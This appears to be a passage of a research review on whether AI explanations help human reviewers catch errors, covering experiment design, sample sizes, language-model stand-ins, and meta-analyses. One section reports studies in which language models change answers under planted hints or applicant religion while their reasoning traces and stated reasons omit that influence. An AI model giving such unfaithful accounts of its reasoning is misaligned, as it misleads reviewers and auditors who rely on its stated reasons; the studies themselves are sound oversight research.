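Performance on the proxy task did not differ between the two explanations, but people making real decisions caught many more errors when the explanation showed similar plates. Preferences were also reversed, with the people making real decisions preferring and trusting the explanation that left them worse at catching errors. When Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments, they got the same main results.

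The researchers suspect that the proxy and real tasks differ because people have to study the explanation to predict the system's answer, but can make a decision without reading it. Other procedures may also force people to pay attention. When 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the similar plates, as people had in the proxy task. Marusich and colleagues made explanations appear word by word and withheld the answer buttons until the text was complete. This encourages reading, but the software people use at work usually lets them skip the text.

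### Who takes part, and for how long

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed 37 studies and found too little testing with the people who would use the systems. They recommend that studies report separately what participants know about the subject, data analysis and AI. For example, a doctor may be able to judge a case from the raw data and so have little use for an explanation that a lay person needs.

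Experts can also respond to advice differently from lay people. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists were reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the advice was correct. They gave up a right answer for a wrong one at a rate of about 7%. A remedy designed for lay people who follow advice too readily could make such experts' decisions worse. It makes sense for the city to try out the procedure with lay people first, if it must, and then test the software with housing officers.

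In a laboratory test, researchers know the right answers and can include as many errors as they want, but the test usually lasts less than an hour. A field trial includes real workloads and consequences and can run long enough for habits to form. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials took account of how people change as they keep using a system. More than half of the trials were medical.

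They distinguish four effects. The made-up figures below show what each would mean for officers deciding their hundredth claim.

| Officers' experience with the software | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Never used it | 62% |
| Use it for the first time on this claim | 74% |
| Have used it on every claim | 70% |
| Used it on 99 claims, then lost it | 58% |

The immediate effect is the gain from using the software for the first time, here 12 points. The habituation effect is the change that comes with repeated use, here a loss of 4 points. The global effect is the sum of the two, a gain of 8 points for officers who always have the software over those who never do. The skilling effect is the difference between officers who have lost the software and those who never had it, here a loss of 4 points.

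A trial that switches the software on and off at random from one claim to the next cannot separate these effects. An officer who has stopped reading files closely may do the same on the unassisted claims, which would make the software look better than it is. The Dane County bail trial had this design. A test for carry-over between cases found none, but it may have been too weak to detect it. Wang and Baiocchi propose that some people have the system throughout, some never have it, and the rest start or stop using it at different times. Their design needs more people for the same precision.

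### How many people

Suppose the city wants to know whether explanations reduce the error detection rate from 50% to 35%. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists, and wants an 80% chance (the statistical power) of detecting a fall of this size. If every judgement came from a different person, the number needed in each group would be

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

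where p₁ is 0.50 and p₂ is 0.35. The first two numbers correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. The result is 167 judgements of wrong recommendations per group. Right recommendations do not count towards it, however many the officers review.

Each officer can judge several errors, but one officer's judgements tend to resemble each other, because a careless officer is likely to miss more than one. If each officer sees m errors and the correlation between their judgements is r, the total has to grow by a factor of

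1 + (m − 1) × r

With four errors per officer and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.6. The city then needs about 267 judgements per group, or 67 officers. With ten errors each, it would need 47 officers per group, and it would need at least 34 however many errors each officer saw. Extra errors also lengthen the test, because if the software is right nine times in ten, an officer has to review about 40 claims to see four errors.

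Recent studies often have only 20 to 25 people per group. On the same assumptions, an experiment with 20 people per group would have about a one-in-three chance of detecting the fall from 50% to 35%, and one with 25 would have about a 40% chance. With 20 per group, the rate would have to fall to about 24% for the experiment to have 80% power.

The groups in the puzzle experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* were too small to tell whether written explanations and predicted probabilities work equally well. Each group had 20 people, who each saw four wrong predictions. The error recovery rate was 16.2% with written explanations and 37.5% with predicted probabilities, yet the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

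Larger studies are feasible. Marusich and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 40 people for each of eight groups, and each person saw about six system errors. By the same calculation, they had roughly a two-in-three chance of detecting such a fall within one of their two tasks, and a more than 90% chance with both tasks combined. They also drew each person's 20 cases from a pool of 46. If everyone sees the same four errors, the result may depend on something peculiar to those four.

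A city with a different baseline or correlation would need different numbers, and a small pilot can provide estimates of both. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* used pilot data to simulate the experiment before setting a target of 50 decision-makers per group.

### Language models as stand-ins for participants

Recruiting this many people is expensive, so some researchers have tested whether language models could replace them. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, ran adapted versions of five earlier studies of explanations on 14 models and compared the models' rankings of the explanations with people's. The average correlation was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

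They compare the models to badly adjusted thermometers, which can still show which of two rooms is warmer. This works if the difference between the two thermometers' errors is smaller than the difference in temperature. But explanations often change people's performance by only a few points, so a small inconsistency in a model's errors can reverse the order.

One of the five studies concerned reliance. Participants judged people's incomes without AI, with advice and highlights, or with advice and similar cases. The models' average correlation with the human ranking of these conditions was 0.67, but with only three conditions, even a random order scores 0.5 or more half the time. No group received advice without an explanation, so the ranking doesn't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the advice, as Kenny and colleagues acknowledge. In a second version, about identifying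 professions from biographies, the models did so well unaided that explanations could improve their performance very little.

Matching the size of an effect is harder than matching a ranking. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) used an experiment in which people saw the beginning of an AI system's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The best language model stand-in missed the human reliance rates by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its estimates of how reliance differed between subject areas, such as mathematics and law, were off by 8.3 points. A simulated repeat of the experiment with human participants would be off by about 3.5 points, and assuming no difference between subject areas would be off by 4.6. Wang and Hu tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so stronger models may do better.

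Greater capability does not always help, though. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had four models answer surveys as people with given characteristics. None of the models, including the larger ones, predicted individual answers better than the best simple statistical method. The models also exaggerated differences between groups. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the models' answers. Detailed descriptions of the imagined person may not solve this, since they had only superficial effects in *What Would GPT Click* (2026), a study of simulated website users.

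When a model stands in for a human reviewer in an experiment, it must also miss the errors that people miss. A model that can solve the case itself may catch them all, and one that does not tire will not skip an explanation as a busy officer might. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) found a large discrepancy between the two groups, partly because the human participants settled for answers that were good enough.

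Models may be more useful for finding faults in the materials before people see them. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) has models answer draft questions, then examines their reasoning for signs that groups might understand a question differently. The city could use this method to look for ambiguous instructions before it recruits officers.

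## When an explanation can help a reviewer find an error

A good test of explanations needs dozens of officers, so it makes sense for the city to work out first which explanations could help. The theory starts from the surprising result that a perfect reasoner would gain nothing from most explanations.

### Why an ideal reviewer needs no explanation

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) consider explanations that software computes from the input and the prediction, as it does when it highlights influential words. They imagine a reviewer who knows how likely each outcome is, given everything on the screen, and always makes the best choice. This is the same kind of rational benchmark that researchers use to measure reliance. Let R be this reviewer's average score, X the facts of the case, Ŷ the system's prediction and Z the explanation. Then

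R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The formal proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell on comparing sources of information, but the idea is simple. Anyone who has X and Ŷ can compute Z, so an ideal reviewer can apply any decision rule that uses all three without being given the explanation. The explanation therefore can't raise their score. It can't lower the score either, because an ideal reviewer can ignore it. By the same reasoning, the prediction adds nothing for an ideal reviewer who has everything the system used.

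In the housing claim, the software's explanation shows that it counted a €400 transfer on 9 March. This saves the officer a search, because they have not read all 14 months of bank statements and worked out which transfers the software must have counted, as an ideal officer would have.

The result depends on the reviewer having the same facts as the system. If the software used a document that the officer cannot open, its explanation can give even an ideal officer new information. When both have the same facts, an explanation can help only by making those facts easier to find or use.

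Guo and colleagues describe how this could work for different people. Some take in the facts imprecisely, like an officer who skims the statements, and an explanation can direct them to the transfer that matters. Others understand the facts but choose badly under time pressure. They can compare the system's reasons with what they know and judge how likely it is to be right. Someone who knows nothing about the subject or the system can't make that comparison. For example, a new officer who has never heard that loans don't count as income has no reason to doubt the software, however clearly it lists the transfers.

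### Three ways to value an explanation

Guo and colleagues define three values, which a researcher can estimate in order. In the table, A stands for the decisions people make without the explanation.

| Value | How to calculate it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | R(X) − R(nothing) | How much an ideal reviewer gains from the facts of each case, compared with knowing only how common each outcome is |
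| Human-complementary | R(X) − R(A) | How much of the useful information is missing from people's own decisions |
| Behavioural | People's average score with the explanation − their score without it | What the explanation does in practice |

The theoretic value depends only on the task, so it is the same for every explanation. If it is close to zero, studying individual cases hardly improves decisions, so no explanation is likely to help much.

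Their main example is a doctor who looks at a chest X-ray and decides whether to order a biopsy. Ordering a biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while not ordering one always scores 0.5. They used hospital records, with blood tests to establish who had heart disease, and put the theoretic value at about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what an ideal doctor would score without seeing the X-rays.

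The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, so the decisions contained almost none of the useful information. But a set of rules simulated these decisions from radiology reports, and real doctors might do better. The researchers also calculated how much an ideal doctor could learn from the explanations alone. Explanations that showed similar patients were more informative than those that scored influential parts of the image, but both conveyed far less than the X-ray. A doctor would still have to use the explanation to read the image better. No doctors took part, so the researchers could not calculate a behavioural value.

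Guo and colleagues estimated behavioural values from two earlier experiments. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, highlighting the influential words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, while highlighting random words raised it by 7. Random highlights can't make the evidence easier to find, so much of the gain probably came from people accepting more advice from a system far more accurate than they were. A positive behavioural value therefore does not show that people found more errors.

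In the other experiment, Bansal and colleagues tested explanations with beer and book reviews, and the explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Most of the explanations added almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already contained. According to Guo and colleagues, a pilot without explanations would have predicted the disappointing result.

### When checking is worth the effort

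An explanation can only help if the reviewer reads it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. They may accept the AI's recommendation, solve the task themselves or use the explanation to check the recommendation. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes checking take less effort than the alternatives.

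Suppose the housing software is wrong on one claim in five. An officer needs 10 minutes to redo a hard claim and 3 minutes to redo an easy one. The officer considers an accepted error as bad as 30 minutes of extra work. One explanation lists the transfers that the software counted and takes 3 minutes to check, while another describes the calculation in long paragraphs and takes 9. Assume for now that either check exposes every error, after which the officer redoes the claim. The average costs in minutes are

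accept = chance of error × cost of an accepted error

redo = time to redo

check = time to check + chance of error × time to redo

| | Accept | Redo | Check the list | Check the paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard claim | 6 | 10 | 5 | 11 |
| Easy claim | 6 | 3 | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| Hard claim, error costs 60 minutes | 12 | 10 | 5 | 11 |

When a hard claim comes without an explanation, the officer's best option is to accept it, which means missing every error. The list makes checking a hard claim worthwhile, but the paragraphs do not. On an easy claim, neither explanation matters because redoing the work is already the best option. If accepting an error is twice as bad for the officer, the officer redoes the work on hard claims even without an explanation.

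Checking is better than accepting when

time to check < chance of error × (cost of an accepted error − time to redo)

For the hard claim, the limit is 4 minutes. If the software improves to one error in a hundred claims, the limit falls to 12 seconds, so officers may stop reading an explanation they used when the software was worse. The limit also halves if the explanation exposes only half of the errors. It depends on how much a missed error harms the officer, which may be much less than it harms a family that loses its rent money.

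Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI system that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the system's proposed route highlighted. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

The highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance in small mazes (10 by 10 squares), but in large ones (50 by 50) it reduced overreliance and people got more mazes right. The researchers had also expected a reduction in medium mazes but did not find one. When the system wrote out its route in words, such as "left, up, right", people accepted more wrong suggestions than with the highlighted route, and about as many as with no explanation.

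In a follow-up with 15 participants, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and no one accepted a wrong suggestion. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. In the last experiment, people chose between doing a maze without the highlighted route for 100 credits and doing it with the route for fewer credits. They gave up about 17 more credits for the route on medium mazes than on small ones.

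These results fit well with the idea that people weigh the effort of checking a suggestion against the benefit, but the mazes were unusually favourable to explanations. Every wrong suggestion came with a visible mistake, and the task was a game with little at stake. The experiments show that people will use an easy and reliable check when they have one. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect that many earlier explanations failed because they did not provide such a check. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, for instance, people may have found the beer reviews too easy to judge to need help, and the explanations of the law school questions too hard to follow.

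### Explanations that let the reviewer verify the answer

Fok and Weld similarly argue that explanations produce complementary performance only to the extent that their content helps people verify the answer. A route through a maze does this very well. Finding it may take a long search, but anyone can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science also have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check.

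The evidence a reviewer needs to verify an answer depends on the question. If the system claims that a maze has a way out, a valid route proves it. A route that crosses a wall doesn't disprove the claim, because another route may work. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, the reviewer would need the shortest routes to all three.

Feature weights cannot show a reviewer whether a forecast is correct. Suppose a system predicts that a defendant will be arrested again and explains that the number of earlier arrests counted most. The judge can confirm that there were three earlier arrests, but nothing on the screen can settle whether there will be a fourth, because that also depends on events that have not happened yet.

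Weights and highlights can sometimes expose a serious fault, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this is rare, because systems often make mistakes for plausible reasons. A system can also give a correct answer for a bad reason. A reviewer who sees the bad reason may wrongly reject the answer, and one who suspends judgement still has to solve the problem from scratch.

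Fok and Weld compared results from 29 decision tasks in earlier studies. They judged that explanations let people verify the system's answer in five of them, including the mazes and trivia questions. In all five, people with explanations outperformed both people working alone and the system alone. The same was true in three other tasks, but there, showing only the system's answer and its confidence had the same effect. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, which may have influenced their judgement.

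Guo and colleagues object that an explanation can help without verifying anything. Learning that a system is often wrong doesn't establish whether it is wrong in the present case, but it may make people rely more on their own knowledge. For example, a notice that the housing software can't read letters could prompt the officer to open the sister's letter. Fok and Weld also accept that knowing when a system tends to fail can improve decisions, so the disagreement is partly about what to call an explanation. For the city, both the notice and the list of transfers are worth testing, because each directs the officer to evidence that can settle the claim.

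### Faithfulness and verifiability

Many researchers judge an explanation by its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reports what produced the output. Fok and Weld argue that verifiability matters more for a single decision. An explanation can have either property without the other.

| | The reviewer can use it to check the answer | The reviewer cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The list of transfers that the software added up | The thousands of numerical weights in a large forecasting model |
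| Unfaithful | A valid route that the software drew after guessing the exit | A fluent reason that the software made up for a forecast |

The valid route is useful even though the software did not find the exit that way. Similarly, mathematicians sometimes guess a result and later prove it by other means. But a faithful explanation of a wrong decision can persuade the reviewer to accept that decision, as the housing software's accurate account of its refusal might have done. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for science, where a faithful explanation describes what a model computes, which may not be how the world works.

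Faithfulness is also hard to measure. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a model refuses a loan because of high debt and a missed payment, either of which would have been enough, and the explanation mentions only the debt. One test removes everything except the debt, and the model still refuses, so the explanation passes. Another test removes only the debt, and the model still refuses because of the missed payment, so the explanation fails. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the right test depends on what the explanation is meant to show and what people will use it for.

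### Whether reasoning traces mention what changed the answer

A reasoning trace looks like a direct record of how a language model reached its answer. To test whether it is, researchers add a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D". If the model changes its answer to D, they look in the trace for a statement that the hint influenced the answer.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a related model without reasoning training. The rates were lower for other hints. When a black square marked the suggested answer, DeepSeek-R1's rate was 25%. When the user asked "Are you sure?", hardly any model that changed its answer gave the question as the reason.

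In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the same kind of test on many more models, 12 in total and all open-weight. Across 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer, the traces acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. A different method of judging the same cases gave an overall rate of 82.6%, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

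Using a rough keyword search, Young also found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. With one model, the figures were 93% and zero. A reviewer who reads only the final answer will therefore miss most of these mentions.

The hints in these tests were part of the question, but something an agent reads in an email or a document may also influence it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as their political views. When an answer matched the preference, the study checked whether the trace recorded a decision to adapt to it. Every model's traces recorded this decision less often when the preference came from a tool than when it was in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Traces also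 recorded it less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably help.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary questions with no planted hints. Some researchers think the hint tests are too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without naming the hint. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers help others, on average, predict what the models will do. However, about 7% of explanations from leading models led every predictor to the wrong conclusion.

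How much an omission matters to a reviewer depends on whether they can check the answer. One of Chua and Evans's questions is which culture people once called the temple-mound builders. The right answer is the Mississippian culture, but the professor in the hint prefers the Hohokam. One response states that the Hohokam were associated with the temple-mound builders and doesn't mention the professor, but a reviewer with an encyclopedia can still find the error. Another response says that the Mississippian culture seems to fit best, then follows the professor anyway. That admission would be a useful warning to a reviewer without an encyclopedia.

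### Why audits for bias are different

When the law restricts the reasons for a decision, a reviewer needs to check those reasons as well as the answer. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant whose debts are above its limit. A reviewer can verify the debts and find the refusal correct. But the refusal is discriminatory if the bank approves people of another religion with equally high debts, which a reviewer cannot discover from this application alone.

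US law requires lenders to tell applicants the main reasons for a refusal. Shanklin and colleagues explain that these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Lawmakers wanted the requirement to discourage discrimination, which would not work if a lender could substitute a harmless reason for the real one. The notice should also help applicants correct mistakes or improve their chances next time, and an inaccurate reason could lead them to fix the wrong thing.

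Fok and Weld limit their argument to individual decisions and treat audits as a separate use of explanations, so this objection does not refute them. It does show that an organisation may need faithful reasons as well as checkable answers. But an auditor can't simply trust the reasons a model gives.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested this by comparing seven language models' decisions on pairs of hiring, loan and university applications that differed in one respect. In one pair, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version and approved the other. Its stated reason for the rejection was that the applicant's debts were too high for their income, and its stated reason for the approval was that good credit outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority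 religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

Either explanation would seem reasonable on its own, so a reviewer can find the problem only by comparing them. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for hiring, where subtle signs such as an applicant's college made models biased, but their stated reasoning showed no trace of this.

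An auditor can therefore look for bias by changing the inputs, without relying on the model's explanations. The city could run its past housing claims again with different names and compare the decisions. This method finds only the influences that someone thinks to test. A language model can suggest candidates, and Arcuschin and colleagues used one to find influences that earlier studies had missed, such as a preference for applicants who speak Spanish. The method also does little for an individual applicant, who receives one decision and cannot rerun the software to check whether the stated reason was the real one.

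## What highlights, examples and counterfactuals did in experiments

Until about 2020, experiments seemed to show that explanations helped people decide with AI. Bansal and colleagues reexamined these experiments, which covered tasks from loan defaults to house prices, and found that the AI would have done better alone in every case. An explanation that merely persuaded people to agree with the AI more often would therefore have raised their accuracy.

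This is why they set the system's accuracy close to people's, at 84% on the 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews and 65% on the 20 law school admission questions. For the reviews, participants earned an extra bonus only if they got more than 90% right, so copying the system was not enough to earn it. They also learned after every answer whether they had been right.

All participants with AI support saw the system's recommendation and its confidence, and one group of about 100 per task saw only these. For the reviews, a second group also saw highlights on the words that counted most towards the recommended verdict, and a third saw highlights for both verdicts in different colours. An adaptive version showed highlights for both verdicts only when the system's confidence was below its median. In another version, a researcher picked the highlighted phrases by hand.

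On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. They reached 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights for the recommended verdict. Explanations brought no significant gain on this task or the other two, and hand-picked phrases did no better than phrases the software picked.

One likely reason is that the confidence figure was already informative. In each set of reviews, seven of the system's eight errors were in the half where its confidence was lower. The adaptive highlights made people less likely to agree with the system in that half, but it was still right on 18 of those 25 reviews, so rejecting more of its advice indiscriminately would have done more harm than good.

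Book reviews were an exception to the usual pattern. When the system was wrong about a book review, people who saw highlights for its verdict did 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues point out that most of these errors were on reviews that people found easy. Participants may have noticed the obvious mistakes and become more careful.

Participants still liked the explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw hand-picked adaptive highlights rated the system's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

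### Showing people the whole model

Highlights explain one recommendation at a time. Another approach is to use a model simple enough for people to see how it works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple formula. Some participants saw the formula, including details such as the $350,000 it added for each bathroom, while others saw only the price it produced. The formula used either two facts about the apartment or eight, but the researchers chose apartments for which both versions almost always gave the same price.

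A weakness of the formula was that it ignored the number of bathrooms relative to bedrooms. The last two apartments in the test each had one bedroom, but one had two bathrooms and the other had three. For the three-bathroom apartment, the formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. Anyone who could see the formula had the information needed to spot the problem.

In the first experiment, people who saw the two-fact formula were best at predicting its output. But they did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, where following it would have improved their estimates. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not. The apartment with two bathrooms had a real sale price, which people with no model estimated best and people who saw a formula estimated worst. A second experiment with lower prices,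 closer to those in the rest of the country, gave much the same results.

The researchers suspected that the formula was distracting people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared among participants who saw a note pointing out the apartment's unusual layout. This suggests that a notice about an unread letter could help the housing officers more than a full description of how the software calculates income.

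### What the pooled results show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To put different tasks on one scale, it expressed the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations of individual scores. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better, the person alone or the system alone.

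The result depended heavily on whether people or the system performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell 0.54 short of the system when the system was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which the system was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People classified 81% of bird pictures correctly alone and 90% with the system. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the system, still below the system's 73%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer.

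Experiments with explanations did not differ significantly from those without. This is weak evidence about the effect of explanations, because the experiments also differed in their tasks, systems and participants. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) makes a more direct comparison by combining the differences between groups within each experiment. The analysis covers 27 articles, and 7,706 people took part in the comparisons with AI-only support.

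| Comparison | Difference in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with an explanation, against no support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice with an explanation, against AI-only support | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, in studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, in studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

Most of the benefit therefore came from the advice. In Bansal and colleagues' beer reviews, individual scores had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so a difference of 0.09 would be about half a point. Even this may be too high, because studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger benefits. Studies had a higher risk if, for example, they dropped participants after assigning them to groups or did not describe how they assigned them. Without the high-risk studies, the estimate falls to 0.07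 and is no longer statistically significant.

Haag also compared three types of explanation, each against AI-only support:

| Type of explanation | Difference in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature highlights and weights | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar cases | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Only highlights and weights had a statistically significant benefit, but the differences between the types could easily be due to chance, so this does not show that highlights and weights work best. The estimates for similar cases and counterfactuals are too uncertain to rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm. People may still like counterfactuals. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of explanations for medical images, describes an experiment with 118 lay people in which counterfactuals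 did better than two other methods on understanding, trust and satisfaction. These ratings do not measure whether people caught more errors.

Haag's figures cover only tasks where people classify cases. They also combine AI-only groups that saw a confidence figure with groups that did not. Explanations probably add less when people already know how confident the system is.

### What average accuracy hides

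Both meta-analyses measure overall performance, which can rise while error detection falls, as it did for the housing officers. If the system is right 90% of the time, people who accept 1 percentage point more of its correct recommendations but catch 9 points fewer of its errors perform equally well overall. An average effect near zero could therefore hide a large drop in error detection.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 lay people to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 images with and without AI support, and the system was right on ten of them. One group saw only the system's prediction and confidence. The other groups also saw a heatmap of the areas that influenced the prediction, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by a language model. The table shows the change in accuracy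 with AI support, in percentage points.

| What people saw | All images | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations rank highest in the first column and lowest in the last. The differences between the first three rows are small, but wrong predictions did more harm when they came with written explanations, and that effect was statistically significant.

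The ranking by accuracy also depends on how often the system is right. Compared with the bare prediction, written explanations raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the system was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If people behaved the same way with a less accurate system, written explanations would raise overall accuracy only if the system was right more than about 58% of the time. For similar images, the gain and the loss were nearly equal (2.3 and 2.4 points), as one would expect if the images simply made people agree with the system more.

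### Heatmaps that helped people inspect

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from professionals who inspect images. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) had 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland each check 200 pictures of circuit boards for defects such as missing components. All the workers saw a quality score from the AI system, and half also saw a heatmap marking where the defect might be. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays with the same two kinds of support.

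| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items people caught and the share of sound items they accepted. It rose in both experiments, but for different reasons.

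Factory workers with heatmaps followed more right predictions and overruled more wrong ones than those without, and they worked just as fast, at about five seconds per picture. Nearly three quarters of those with heatmaps did better than the system alone. The d′ calculated from the group averages rises from about 2.6 to 4.1, a very large improvement in discrimination.

The radiologists with heatmaps followed more correct predictions but overruled fewer wrong ones. Their d′, a measure of how well they told correct predictions from wrong ones, rose only from about 0.79 to 0.94, so they were mostly just more willing to accept the system's predictions. They found no more lesions than the other group, but their balanced accuracy was higher because they reported a lesion on about 23% of the clear X-rays instead of 32%. This reduction in false alarms is useful because a false alarm can lead to an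 unnecessary CT scan, but it doesn't mean the radiologists got better at detecting the system's errors.

The drop in overruled errors is uncertain. The system's scores imply that it was wrong on only five of the 50 X-rays, so the two groups differed by about a third of an error per radiologist. Most of the system's errors that radiologists accepted must have been false alarms, because the radiologists missed less than one lesion each on average. The factory result is also based on few errors, with five wrong predictions among the 200 pictures.

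The heatmaps probably worked so well in the factory because workers could see whether the system was right. A missing component is obvious to a worker who looks at the marked spot. The workers also had a picture of a faultless board beside the one they were checking, and the heatmap marked places where faulty and faultless boards differed. They had about ten seconds for each picture, and the heatmap saved them from having to search it. This fits the argument that explanations help when they make an answer easier to check.

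Specialist knowledge seems to have mattered less. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with lay people recruited online, heatmaps still raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the workers. A lung lesion is harder to verify than a factory defect, because it can be small and the marked area may not show whether anything is there. But the factory and lung experiments differed in many ways, and neither tested these possible reasons separately. In the factory experiment, 14% of the boards had defects, a higher rate than in normal production, and the workers all came from one shift.

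### Doctors and image explanations

Medical regulators have hoped that explanations would let doctors catch a faulty model. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw predictions from an ordinary model and from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the participants also saw heatmaps.

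| | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, heatmaps improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have helped somewhat, but even a gain of 7.2 points would not have undone the harm from those models.

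The model's flaw was sometimes visible in its heatmap. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that tended to predict pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted the bones, whose density indicates age, instead of the lungs. Some participants still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. This was a close to ideal case for a highlight to expose a bad reason, but participants had to understand that the coloured bones meant the model was relying on age.

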